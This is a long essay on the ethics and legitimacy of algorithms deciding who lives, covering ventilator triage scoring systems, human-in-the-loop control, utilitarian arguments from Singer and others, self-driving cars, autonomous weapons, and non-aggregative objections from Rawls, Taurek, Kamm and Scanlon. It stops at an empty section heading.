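# Can algorithms legitimately make life-and-death decisions?

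## What it means for an algorithm to decide who lives

The ethics of algorithmic life-and-death decisions, a topic in both applied ethics and political philosophy, concerns whether a machine may rightfully decide who receives scarce treatment, who bears a risk of injury and whom a weapon attacks. In this debate, an algorithm is any procedure that turns information about a case into an output by steps a machine could carry out, so a paper score sheet counts as one. Most of the disputed procedures involve a harm-benefit calculation, which assigns numbers to the expected harms and benefits of each option and chooses by comparing the totals.

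### Two patients and one ventilator

Suppose two patients need the last free ventilator in an intensive care unit during a pandemic. One is a woman with advanced cancer. Her doctors expect the cancer to kill her within a year, but she will probably recover from her infection, and they put her risk of dying in hospital at 20 percent. The other is a man who has no long-term illness, but his organs are failing and his risk of dying in hospital is 60 percent.

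The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, ranks such patients by points and gives priority to the lowest score. Patients get one point for a risk of death below 25 percent, rising in steps to four points for a risk above 75 percent. They get four more if clinicians expect an end-stage illness to kill them within a year anyway. The woman therefore scores 1 + 4 = 5, the man scores 3, and he gets the ventilator. The policy also takes off one point for frontline essential workers and another for people from highly disadvantaged neighbourhoods, so if the woman is a bus driver from such a neighbourhood, she drops to 3 as well. The younger of the two then has priority if the gap in age is significant, and otherwise the hospital chooses between them at random.

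New York State's 2015 guidelines would give the ventilator to the other patient. Han and Koch (2020), in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, explain that the revised guidelines narrowed "survival" to surviving the current medical episode, because longer forecasts allow personal bias and opinions about quality of life to influence the decision. New York ranks patients by the SOFA score, which rates dysfunction in six organ systems and adds the ratings for a total from 0 to 24 (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Simulating crisis triage*). Patients who score below 7 come first, and those between 8 and 11 come second. If the woman scores 5 and the man 10, she goes first, and her cancer does not count against her.

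The same kind of conflict occurs with real patients. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the records of critically ill patients without COVID-19. One put 4.3 percent of admissions in the lowest priority group and the other put 8.9 percent there, and the two groups contained substantially different people.

Walsh and colleagues built a simulation to compare eight such rules, and two of the eight are a plain lottery and first come, first served. Both are algorithms in the sense above, yet neither calculates anybody's benefit. So a person can object to weighing lives and have no quarrel with an impartial procedure, or accept the weighing and insist that a human being do it. (None of the eight rules decided anyone's fate in the records that Walsh and colleagues used. In the New York health system they studied, care in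 the spring of 2020 came close to formal rationing without reaching it, and every patient in the cohort got a ventilator.)

### Correct, accepted and legitimate

Whether the man or the woman should have the ventilator is a question about the correctness of the decision, and it has a factual part and a moral part. Better data can help establish whether she really has a 20 percent risk of dying in hospital and less than a year to live, but it will not settle the moral question of whether a death expected next year should count today. The University of Pittsburgh policy gives equal priority to a patient with three years to live and a patient with thirty, other things being equal, to avoid penalising people whose lives disability or unfair social conditions have shortened. People can disagree with that policy on moral grounds without making a mistake in the calculation.

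Surveys and focus groups can measure whether the public accepts a decision-maker, but not whether it has the right to decide, because people can believe it has a right it lacks. New York's task force held thirteen focus groups in 2011 because it thought the public would accept guidelines only if they reflected the public's own values. *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, quotes one participant who wanted a human always involved in critical fields like healthcare and another who thought some individual decisions could go ahead without human oversight. Such findings matter to anyone who runs a hospital.

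*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) makes this point against much of the writing on automated decisions. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. The public is, if anything, more likely to misjudge automated systems, because the software is often proprietary and seems objective, and because people rarely re-examine what they use every day.

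Legitimacy is the right of a person, body or system to make a decision that binds or affects others. Stone and Mittelstadt, borrowing from the philosopher Seth Lazar, separate who holds a power from how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency all concern how they use it. In their example, a gifted investor has no right to take over the finances of a friend who wastes money, even if the investor would certainly manage them better. Likewise, a stranger with an excellent survival model has no right to walk onto a ward and reassign the ventilators, even if every reassignment would be an improvement.

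On this account, the power belongs to the people who design the system, deploy it and act on its output, and each of them needs a legitimate claim to that power. An institution that already has legitimate authority does not need to earn it again, but automation often gives some of the power to someone new. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a risk score used in pretrial detention, its maker Northpointe gained an influence over people's liberty that had previously belonged to the state. A hospital that buys a triage score may give the vendor similar influence over its patients.

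Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. On that view, a good enough record could by itself confer the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that people can still have a moral complaint even when the results are good. They also concede that using illegitimate power can be justified all things considered. For example, the apartheid government had no right to rule South Africa, but it was still better that it enforced the law against murder. There is a separate dispute over whether consent, shared public reasons or a democratic mandate can confer the right to decide.

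### Formulas, predictors and models that reason in words

The Pittsburgh point table is a fixed formula that people wrote and anyone can read. A family that doubts a patient's score can have it recalculated. They can also see the moral choices in the formula, which penalizes patients four points if they are expected to die within the year and gives one point back if they drive a bus.

To build a learned predictor, developers instead fit a program to past records, and the program then estimates the chance of some outcome for a new patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out that machine learning is typically opaque even to experts, who may not know what pattern the system has found. The moral choices now lie in what the developers chose to predict and in the cut-off that users apply to the result. Survival to discharge and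 survival for a year are both reasonable things to predict, and for the two patients above the choice between them could decide who gets the ventilator. Distortions in the past records also carry over into the estimate. The Pittsburgh policy cites evidence that existing risk scores overestimate deaths among Black patients compared with white patients.

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, was not built for triage, but it can read both patients' charts and write a case for one of them. Nobody has set beforehand how much a year of life or a dependent child should count, so the weighting is formed as the model generates its answer and may change with the wording of the request. People can read the reasons it gives, unlike the inner workings of a predictor, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

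Working systems mix these types. The Pittsburgh table uses a fixed rule to add up a risk predictor's score and a doctor's individual judgement about the coming year. An objection to one component may not apply to another. Opacity is a fair complaint about a predictor but a poor one about a table of points, which is far more open to the charge that it ignores whatever its designers did not foresee.

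### Advice, defaults and delegated decisions

How a system produces its output does not determine how far that output settles the outcome. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* notes that a medical system may be autonomous in producing a diagnosis without having any autonomy over what happens next. An output is advice when a person makes the decision and treats the output as one consideration, as when a radiologist reviews a scan on which a program has flagged likely abnormalities. It is a default when it takes effect unless somebody overrides it. A decision is delegated when the algorithm, and no person, determines the outcome in the particular case.

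Engineers and lawyers usually describe these arrangements by where the human stands relative to "the loop". A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, and a person over the loop only sets goals and reviews overall results. Usage varies, and people who write about weapons add "out of the loop" for systems that select and strike targets with no human input.

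*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a gate and is in the loop; if it continues, the person is a switch and is on the loop. A machine that acts once a human approves may seem similar to one that gives the human a few seconds to veto, but only the second will act if the human doesn't respond.

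Baum and Laux use a car as their example. The driver is in the loop when the car asks for confirmation of each lane change, and on the loop when it picks its own route unless the driver objects. The car also brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could step in, so a person can influence the braking only by setting its thresholds beforehand. Baum and Laux classify this last arrangement as a special kind of on-the-loop control, but it fits better under "over the loop", which *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) associates with power over a system's goals and constraints. One driver can therefore hold all three positions on a single journey.

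A person's position in the loop is a poor guide to who decides, as the triage officer's role shows. Under the Pittsburgh policy, a physician assigns every priority score, so a human is in the loop for each patient. But the physician may not apply any principle or belief from outside the document, and a patient refused a ventilator at the outset can appeal only by claiming that the team made an error in the score or the tiebreaker. In New York, the officer has no direct contact with the patient and works from data that the attending doctor supplies. Once the inputs are in, the table determines the outcome, so the decision is very nearly delegated to it, even though a person carries it out.

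Conversely, an algorithm's advice can determine the outcome. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, which Baum and Laux cite, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping terms like "human in the loop" for most decision systems. Early robots, it notes, had an actual loop in which sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the motors, and an engineer could wire a human into the circuit. A system that scores patients or borrowers has no such return path, so calling a person "in the loop" reassures people without telling them what that person does. The paper recommends asking instead what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is for it. This is sound advice, though the terms are too well established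 to avoid. It is a further question whether the person has meaningful human control, in the sense that the system responds to human reasons and someone who understood it can answer for the outcome.

### Sharing out, endangering and killing

Ventilator triage and organ allocation both ration treatment when there is not enough for everyone who needs it, and both rely on forecasts. Under the American rules, for example, a patient's priority for a lung transplant depends partly on the chance of surviving the year after the transplant and partly on the danger of going without one.

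Self-driving vehicles mostly distribute risk. Human drivers kill roughly a million people a year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the hope is that software will kill fewer. The software's important decisions are about speed, following distance and when to overtake, and each slightly raises or lowers the danger to people nobody can identify in advance. Public discussion has focused instead on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, but according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any car will ever face such a choice. For the risks of ordinary driving, the encyclopedia recommends asking who is exposed, who benefits and who decides. A pedestrian may bear the risk of a faster journey without benefiting from it, whereas in triage the patients who may lose also stood to gain.

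An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. When the target is a person, the purpose of the decision is to kill, whereas in the other cases the designers would avoid deaths if they could.

Moral theories vary in how they treat these differences. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, counting everyone affected equally. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best total outcome. Theories of relational ethics hold that duties arise from relationships between people, as in care ethics and ubuntu, a southern African tradition of thought.

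An argument can work for one kind of decision and fail for another. The University of Pittsburgh policy defends giving priority to likely survivors on utilitarian grounds, but adds a defence that a non-utilitarian could accept: everyone has a claim on society for protection against an early death, and where society cannot meet all these claims, it should meet as many as it can. That is plausible for ventilators, because both patients need the same machine. It is harder to apply to a weapon, because the person targeted is not competing for a scarce resource, and the attacker could meet that person's claim by not firing. Similarly, the objection that no machine should aim to kill a person hardly applies to braking software, which is not meant to kill anyone.

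The boundaries are not always clear, even inside one hospital. Under the Pittsburgh policy, the triage team reassesses patients who are already on ventilators and, if others are waiting, withdraws the machine from those who have clearly deteriorated. This is formally the same as any other allocation, but the policy acknowledges that taking a ventilator away may cause "heightened moral concern" and gives these patients a fuller appeal, before a committee independent of the triage team. It also forbids hospitals to take a ventilator from someone who arrives already dependent on it for a chronic condition, even though that machine might save another patient just as well.

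## The utilitarian case for machine decisions

A utilitarian would ask why the patient with the chronic condition should keep a ventilator that could do someone else more good. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* (Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson, 2020) explains that utilitarians see no moral difference between a death that results from an act and one that results from an omission. On this view, taking a ventilator away is no worse than never providing it, and arriving first gives a patient no better claim. A utilitarian could still defend the exemption, but only by its effects, for instance if people who depend on ventilators would otherwise stay away from hospitals. Utilitarians also judge the choice of decision-maker by its effects, so their case for machines rests on the outcomes of machine decisions.

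### From equal interests to machines

The case begins with equal consideration of interests, the principle that a benefit or harm of a given size matters equally whoever receives it. Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, extends the principle to other species. In an interview, Catorze's *Peter Singer* (2025), he said that a person's suffering has no more moral importance than a cow's. The principle allows different treatment when interests differ in size. If a drug would give one patient forty more years and another a week, a utilitarian gives more weight to the first patient's interest in it.

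The next step is that only outcomes matter. *Systemising triage*, a study of COVID-19 guidelines, notes that on this view the agent's motivation is irrelevant and no act is wrong in itself. Since nobody knows the outcomes beforehand, the utilitarian works with expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write this for machine-learning researchers as a rule for picking an action. In slightly simplified notation, the best action is the one that maximises

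Σ p(c | a) · v(c)

where p(c | a) is the probability that consequences c follow from action a, and v(c) is the value of those consequences. Deontological theories fit into the same notation as limits on which actions are available before any maximising begins.

The utilitarian formula does not specify who or what should choose the action. If a machine would choose better than a doctor or a driver, once all the side effects of handing over the choice are counted, a utilitarian has no objection in principle to letting it choose, and even has a duty to do so. Savulescu and colleagues point out that for a utilitarian, failing to take the better course is equivalent to intentionally causing the harm it would have averted, so a health minister who rejects a life-saving algorithm is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented.

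On the utilitarian view, legitimacy depends entirely on results. Society may be right to let only hospitals ration ventilators, but only because letting strangers do it would turn out badly.

The argument that machines should make these decisions because they produce better outcomes is inferred from utilitarian theory. Singer's own remarks on AI are more guarded, and in neither of the two pieces cited here does he say that a machine should make the final decision about who lives. In the World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016), he wrote that driverless cars will save lives because they will make fewer mistakes than human drivers, but he left open whether a car should swerve to avoid a child if that endangers its passengers. In an interview with the Inter-American Development Bank, he suggested that AI could help doctors and nurses notice moral questions they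 might overlook, and added that this was "not about getting definitive answers".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a machine far more intelligent than people could easily surpass them in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. But he also held that its designers would have to supply its original motivations, so somebody must still choose what it should value.

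### Why Singer counts years

Singer has argued much more directly about what a triage algorithm should count. The usual unit in health economics is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year of healthy life is worth 1, a year in poor health is worth less than 1, and being dead is worth 0, so ten years at a quality of 0.7 come to seven QALYs. A state worse than death has a negative value. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which the World Health Organization uses to compare diseases, measures lost health, so a good treatment gains QALYs and averts DALYs. DALYs are the years lost to early death plus the years people live in less than full health, weighted by how bad their condition is.

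Singer's 2020 newspaper column *Is age discrimination acceptable?* discusses the Italian intensive-care doctors who had reluctantly supported rationing ventilators partly by age. He thinks talk of "saving lives" is misleading, because medicine can only prolong lives. He counts a year of healthy life equally for a teenager and a 90-year-old, so curing the teenager usually does more good because it usually adds more years.

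In his main argument, Singer asks the reader to imagine being the parent of a newborn girl. She is likely to catch a dangerous virus at some point, and her risk of catching it and of dying from it is the same at every age. Drug A works only for people under 40 and drug B only for people over 40. The health service can afford to produce just one, and parents may vote on which. A parent who expects the child's life to be good should vote for drug A, because the child would lose far more by dying at 20 than at 60. Singer concludes that favouring the young can be in everyone's interest. This reasoning does not extend to favouring one race, because everyone who is old was once young but no Black person was ever white. He limits the conclusion to life-saving treatment, and it does not justify employers in preferring younger applicants.

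This argument works well for age because the same girl would gain from drug A and lose from not having drug B, so the parent is weighing one part of her life against another. In triage, one person gets the extra years and a different person dies. Singer can reply that a policy adopted early enough treats everyone alike over a lifetime, which is roughly true for age but not for a disability that some people have from birth and most never have.

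### One ventilator, two totals

Suppose one ventilator is available for two new patients. It would raise Patient A's chance of survival from 10 to 40 percent and Patient B's from 30 to 80 percent. If they survived, A would live about 50 more years and B about 12. Everyone accepts these forecasts.

| What the hospital counts | Gain if A gets it | Gain if B gets it | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
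| Lives | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |
| Life-years | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | A |
| Life-years, up to ten per person | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | B |
| QALYs, if A's health rates 0.3 and B's rates 1 | 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 | 6 × 1 = 6 | B |

The sums are right in every row, and choosing between the rows is a moral decision. A hospital that counts lives values each person's survival equally, however long it lasts, while one that counts all the years values longer survival more. The cap in the third row would suit someone who thinks that everybody has an equal claim to a decent stretch of further life and a weaker claim to more. Lockwood (1988) noted that the natural response to scarce treatment is to put resources where they will do "the most good", and then asked what that phrase means. A programmer has to answer that question before the software can run, even if the answer is a default setting that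 nobody discussed.

In theory, utilitarians aim for the most well-being over time, which favours A, since these two patients are in equal health. In practice they may choose otherwise. The triage algorithm that Savulescu and colleagues propose gives first priority to patients with a high chance of survival and a short expected time on the ventilator, because that saves the most lives. Length and quality of life count only if ventilators are still short, and then only through a rough threshold, such as five further years in normal health. They prefer a threshold because predicting an individual's QALYs is complex and uncertain. A and B would both pass it, so if they needed the ventilator for the same length of time, B would get it for having the better chance of survival.

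The conflict may also be less common than the example suggests. In the simulations reported in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, the ventilator rules that saved more lives also saved more life-years on average. Some philosophers, following John Taurek, object more fundamentally that no one should add up either lives or years across different people.

### Cars that share out risk

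In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, Singer and Yip Fai Tse expect buyers in an unregulated market to want self-driving cars that protect the people inside, even at a much greater risk to pedestrians. If every car worked like that, more people would die than if every car gave equal weight to those inside and outside it. They argue that only regulation requiring impartiality can prevent this, and they compare the problem to the tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible uses of a shared resource together ruin it for everyone.

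Suppose a self-protective setting prevents one passenger death a year for every 100,000 cars but causes three more pedestrian deaths. Each buyer has a reason to choose it, because the benefit goes to the buyer's own household and the harm falls almost entirely on strangers. If every buyer chooses it, total deaths rise by two a year per 100,000 cars, and the buyers face the extra danger themselves whenever they walk. No single buyer can fix this by choosing the impartial setting. So the argument from consequences leads to a public authority that sets the rule. Singer and Tse do not say which authority has the right to set it, or how the public should have a say.

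They also say "it could be argued" that using the latest driverless cars now is justified, even if the cars are less safe than the average human driver, because doing so will save many more lives in the long run. They word this cautiously and don't firmly recommend it. They add that once the cars are good enough, society might restrict human drivers to lower speeds or ban them altogether.

Suppose that early release causes 500 extra deaths a year for four years, and that the experience gained lets a fleet that will prevent 20,000 deaths a year arrive two years sooner. Early release would then cause 2,000 deaths and prevent 40,000. Even if the safer fleet arrived only five weeks sooner, the deaths caused and prevented would be roughly equal. That ought to make a utilitarian suspicious as well as impressed, since a large enough future benefit makes almost any number of early deaths look acceptable.

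The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that companies learn something on public roads that they could not learn almost as quickly from simulation or from cars with trained safety drivers; otherwise the extra deaths bring no benefit. The second is that early crashes do not set the technology back. If a scandal led to a ban that delayed the safer fleet by a year, early release would add 20,000 deaths instead of preventing 40,000. The risk may also fall unevenly. Singer and Tse cite a 2019 study suggesting that the cars' software was worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, and they say that companies can and should fix such faults. But an early release would expose those pedestrians to the greatest danger before the faults were fixed.

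Singer and Tse also ask whether cars should avoid hitting animals, and which ones. All vertebrates and some invertebrates can suffer. An animal hit by a car may not die at once, and its mate or dependent young may suffer too. A programmer who leaves animals out of the calculation gives them a value of zero, which violates equal consideration. Equal consideration still allows a car to favor a child over a hedgehog, because a utilitarian may think the child has far more to lose.

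### Arkin's argument for weapons

The best-known version of this reasoning as applied to war comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave. Soldiers under fire may shoot too soon out of fear or take revenge for dead friends, and in a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can have it hold fire until it has identified a target with confidence, even if that means losing the robot. It also feels no anger and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin argues that such machines, though imperfect, could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and that if they can, using them would spare civilians.

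His case for using the weapons rests on consequences, but the software he proposes is not utilitarian. It includes a component he calls an ethical governor, which blocks any attack that the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid. In Card and Smith's terms, the governor removes actions from the list before any maximising begins. A utilitarian can accept this if machines with fixed prohibitions kill fewer innocent people than machines that weigh every case afresh.

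But a utilitarian would have to count more than Arkin's comparison does. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), urges people to ask whether current developments are likely to lead to a more violent future, not only how to make weapons comply with the law. If autonomous weapons halved the number of civilians killed in each war, but made governments so much more willing to go to war that they fought three times as many wars, civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin's argument concerns conduct within a war, so it could be right about that and still fail to justify the weapons.

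### Harris's charge of discrimination

The philosopher John Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, objects to using QALYs to choose between patients. He accepts that they are a sensible way to choose between two treatments for the same patient, since most people would prefer a shorter healthy life to a longer one in severe discomfort. In his example, seven people will die without treatment. Six would gain one year each and the seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation is so expensive that the hospital cannot treat everyone. Maximising QALYs would mean treating George, because his seven years outnumber the six that the others would gain in total. Harris says that this gives no value to the lives of the other six, who each want to go on living as much as George does.

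Harris holds that the value of a life is above all its value to the person living it, and that each life counts for one. A health service should therefore save as many lives as it can, rather than as many life-years as it can, and should choose without preference when it cannot save everyone. He objects that QALYs disadvantage old people, who nearly always have fewer years to gain, and subject disabled people to what he calls double jeopardy. A person who would survive an accident with paraplegia has already suffered one misfortune, and then has a weaker claim to life-saving treatment because the QALY scale rates life with paraplegia lower. Harris considers choosing between people by life expectancy as unwarranted as choosing by race or gender.

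*Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) replies that Harris's rule would have a hospital postpone the deaths of two 90-year-olds by a month rather than give a teenager several more decades. To a utilitarian, this treats people equally only by ignoring how much each of them stands to lose. Harris does allow that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, though he leaves that judgement to the patient. But if the length of the extra time can matter when it is very short, he needs to explain why it stops mattering as soon as the patient wants it.

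In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995) set out to identify what is sound in the charge of double jeopardy and to answer it. Pomona College's course notes, *QALYs and the original position*, summarise the argument. QALYs often favour people in poor health when a treatment improves quality of life, because they have more to gain. Singer and colleagues concede that the opposite can happen when the treatment saves lives. They appeal to the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's device of choosing rules for society without knowing which person in it one will be. They argue that self-interested people behind the veil would want treatment to go to whoever has most to gain from it.

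In one case from Singer and colleagues, two men need the same heart. Otto would live 20 years with it and Richard 38. The Pomona notes add a calculation that Singer and colleagues did not make. Someone with an even chance of being either man can expect 0.5 × 38 = 19 years if Richard is certain to get the heart. If the hospital tosses a coin, they can expect (0.25 × 20) + (0.25 × 38) = 14.5 years.

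Harris answered that everyone has an equal interest in staying alive, and that random selection at least makes everybody eligible to survive. McKie, Kuhse, Singer and colleagues replied in *Another peep behind the veil* that being eligible is no benefit: "A 100% chance of a 50% chance is still only a 50% chance." That seems right, but it does not show that people behind the veil would maximise years. Otto and Richard are an easy case because the heart is equally certain to save either man. Patients A and B are harder because someone who might be either of them has a 45 percent chance of surviving if the ventilator goes to B and only 35 percent if it goes to A, but giving it to A yields more expected years, 11.8 against 7.3. Even if everyone behind the veil is impartial, those who most want to avoid dying now would choose a rule that favours B, and those who want the most life would choose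 one that favours A.

The utilitarian reply is stronger on age than on disability. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that disabled people do not necessarily have lower well-being, and that comparing well-being between people is difficult. They suggest that a rich country could limit judgements about quality of life to extreme cases such as permanent unconsciousness. They also see utilitarian reasons to avoid ranking disadvantaged groups lower, since the resulting social divisions might do more harm than the extra years of life gained would do good.

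Governments have tended to side with Harris on disability. *Bubbles under the wallpaper* describes how his objection became nationally prominent in the United States, where the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration care by QALYs, calling it discriminatory. In Britain, according to *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, the health guidance body NICE told doctors during the pandemic not to treat a frailty score as a rigid cut-off.

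### Winkett and the doctor in the room

Singer defended rules of this kind in a written debate with Lucy Winkett, an Anglican priest, in the magazine *Prospect*. Much of their exchange concerns who should make the judgement. Winkett objects to settling such cases by a general rule. She thinks that decisions in an emergency room should depend at least as much on the experience and wisdom of the people there as on rules. She would train doctors to examine their own biases, debate real cases with them throughout their careers, and then trust them. She accepts some guidance, however, and would prosecute abuses.

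In reply, Singer cites the case of a hospital in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, which the journalist Sheri Fink described in *Five Days at Memorial*. Without clear guidance, he says, people follow their biases and favour those who resemble them. He also reports that the intensive-care directors he taught found it hard to make such decisions without principles, sometimes while the family argued with them, and wanted rules they could use to explain what they had done. Winkett suspects that they wanted rules partly because they feared being sued. She also points out that people once made rules that ranked others by skin colour or gender, so rules can be biased just as doctors can. Singer answers that those rules were wrong and that people can give reasons to show it.

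Singer is more persuasive about hospitals under pressure, where an exhausted doctor with no guidance is likely to be inconsistent. But his argument supports principles that doctors apply, and delegating the decision to a machine requires a further argument. The directors wanted something they could "use to justify and explain" their choices, which a points table provides and an opaque predictor may not. Winkett's last point is that all human lives have equal value regardless of length. Consistency would not answer this, because in her view even a machine that applied Singer's rule flawlessly would be applying a mistaken rule.

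### A utilitarian's reasons to hold back

A utilitarian can accept everything so far and still object to letting a particular machine allocate ventilators. One reason is that nobody has a satisfactory v(c) to put into the formula, and a machine that maximises the wrong quantity will do so consistently. Card and Smith point out that there may be no fair way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and no practical way to estimate future well-being. A simple total also ranks two societies with the same total as equally good, even if one is far more unequal. They conclude that no measure is universally acceptable, and that pressing for one as correct is a political act.

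In an email exchange at the end of *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025), Singer says that utilitarians should treat the precautionary principle as an application of their theory, not as a separate rule. It covers choices that will probably bring a moderate gain but carry a slight risk of a major disaster, and it serves as a reminder that people are bad at giving very low probabilities enough weight. The choice to use software for life-and-death decisions can fit that description. In 2016, Singer warned that the real world, unlike a board game, is unpredictable enough to expose a software error with disastrous consequences.

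Scale makes such errors worse. A doctor who underestimates the survival chances of patients with asthma harms those patients on one ward, and a colleague may notice. If 500 hospitals use a model with the same fault, it harms asthma patients in all of them, and no hospital's results look odd beside its neighbours'. But a single correction can repair the fault everywhere, while correcting 500 doctors would take much longer. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly somebody finds the fault, so a utilitarian has good reason to fund monitoring before more automation.

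A utilitarian calculation also includes a policy's effect on trust. If disabled people believe that the triage software ranks them last, some will delay going to hospital, and the resulting deaths count against the policy even if the belief is mistaken. Savulescu and colleagues also warn that powerful people can abuse some rules, such as those that rank patients by their worth to society. They would probably limit such priority to essential workers, who are fairly easy to identify.

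In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules such as "don't kill" and "be honest", because under pressure they calculate badly and tend to favour themselves. At the critical level, with time and good information, they work out which act would be best and which rules are worth having. Only an "archangel", a being with perfect knowledge of every outcome, could do all its thinking at the critical level.

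Savulescu and colleagues place their triage algorithm at Hare's intuitive level, rather than treating it as something close to his archangel. It is a rule of thumb that people design in calm conditions so that doctors can act quickly in bad ones, and its answer will sometimes differ from that of a full calculation. That is a reason to let someone override it in cases its designers never considered, such as a patient whose blood test is abnormal for a harmless reason. But Hare argued for rules because people under pressure make exceptions badly. A utilitarian would allow the override only if doctors who use it save more lives than they lose.

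## The objection that lives may not be added up

Weighing the lives an override saves against the lives lost because of it assumes that lives may be added up. Many philosophers reject that assumption. Their objection applies to anyone who makes the calculation, whether a doctor working by hand or a machine.

### Separate persons

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." In his view, utilitarians take reasoning that is sensible within one life and apply it to a whole society as if its members were one person. Someone who has a tooth pulled accepts an hour of pain to avoid a month of it, but a patient who dies so that others can live longer gets nothing in return.

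Robert Nozick made a related argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He said there are only different people with their own lives, and no larger being who suffers one person's loss and enjoys another's gain. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Somebody who accepts a side constraint against murder will not commit one, whatever it would prevent, while somebody whose goal was to minimise murders might commit one to prevent five.

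Neither argument settles whom to rescue. If two groups need the same drug and there is only enough for one, a doctor can help either group without violating anyone's rights.

### Taurek's coin

John Taurek discussed a choice of this kind in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). One person, David, needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging the five. Taurek inferred that someone else who likes David may give it to him. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an even chance.

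John Taurek said he would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because their value to him adds up. With people, he thought the loss *to* the individual matters, not the loss *of* the individual, and no individual suffers five deaths. Similarly, many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine.

Hospitals face Taurek's choice whenever one patient needs a ventilator for thirty days and three others need it for ten days each. The triage algorithm that Savulescu and colleagues propose favours short stays, so it would save the three. Harris, who refused to count life-years, would also save the three, but Taurek would toss a coin.

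Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that David may favour his own life because it is his, but that this does not permit a stranger holding the drug to favour it too. He also denied that counting people slights anyone: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek could answer that tossing a coin also gives each person equal weight. That is true, but the coin toss becomes harder to defend as the numbers grow, since it would let a million people die half the time to give one person an even chance.

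### Saving more people without a sum

Other opponents of utilitarianism have tried to show, without adding up lives, that a rescuer should save the larger group. In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Frances Kamm compares outcomes in three steps, using a case in which a rescuer can save either A, or both B and C.

1. It is just as bad if only A dies as if only B dies.
2. It is worse if B and C both die than if only B dies, because it is worse for C and better for nobody.
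3. So it is worse if B and C both die than if only A dies.

Taurek would object to the first step because A's death is much worse for A, and he did not accept that an outcome can be worse without being worse for someone in particular. Kamm also recognised that bringing about the better outcome might be unfair, so she added a second argument. In it, A's claim to be rescued balances B's, and C's additional claim tips the scale towards saving B and C.

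T. M. Scanlon defended a similar view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no individual could reasonably reject. If the rescuer would toss a coin between A and B, and would still toss it after C joins B, C can complain that her life made no difference. Michael Otsuka objected that C's claim wins only in combination with B's, since on its own it would tie with A's. If so, the argument does weigh a group's claims together.

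Even so, Scanlon's view differs from simply adding up complaints. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match that a vast audience is watching. A utilitarian who adds up every viewer's disappointment must leave Jones there if the audience is large enough. Scanlon instead compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no viewer's is nearly as serious.

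Jens Timmermann suggested a compromise in *The Individualist Lottery* (2004). The rescuer draws one name from everyone in danger, saves that person, and then saves anyone else in the same place. With one person in one place and five in another, the one has a 1 in 6 chance of being saved and the five have a 5 in 6 chance. On average 1.7 people die, compared with 3 under Taurek's coin toss and 1 if the rescuer always goes to the five.

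All these rules are easy to program. Spiegel (2024) writes in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that the number of people a rescue robot can save is decisive on a consequentialist view but not on a deontological one, which gives everyone a right to an equal chance. This account of deontology fits Taurek well, but Kamm and Scanlon, who are not utilitarians, would still send the robot to the larger group.

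### The switch and the footbridge

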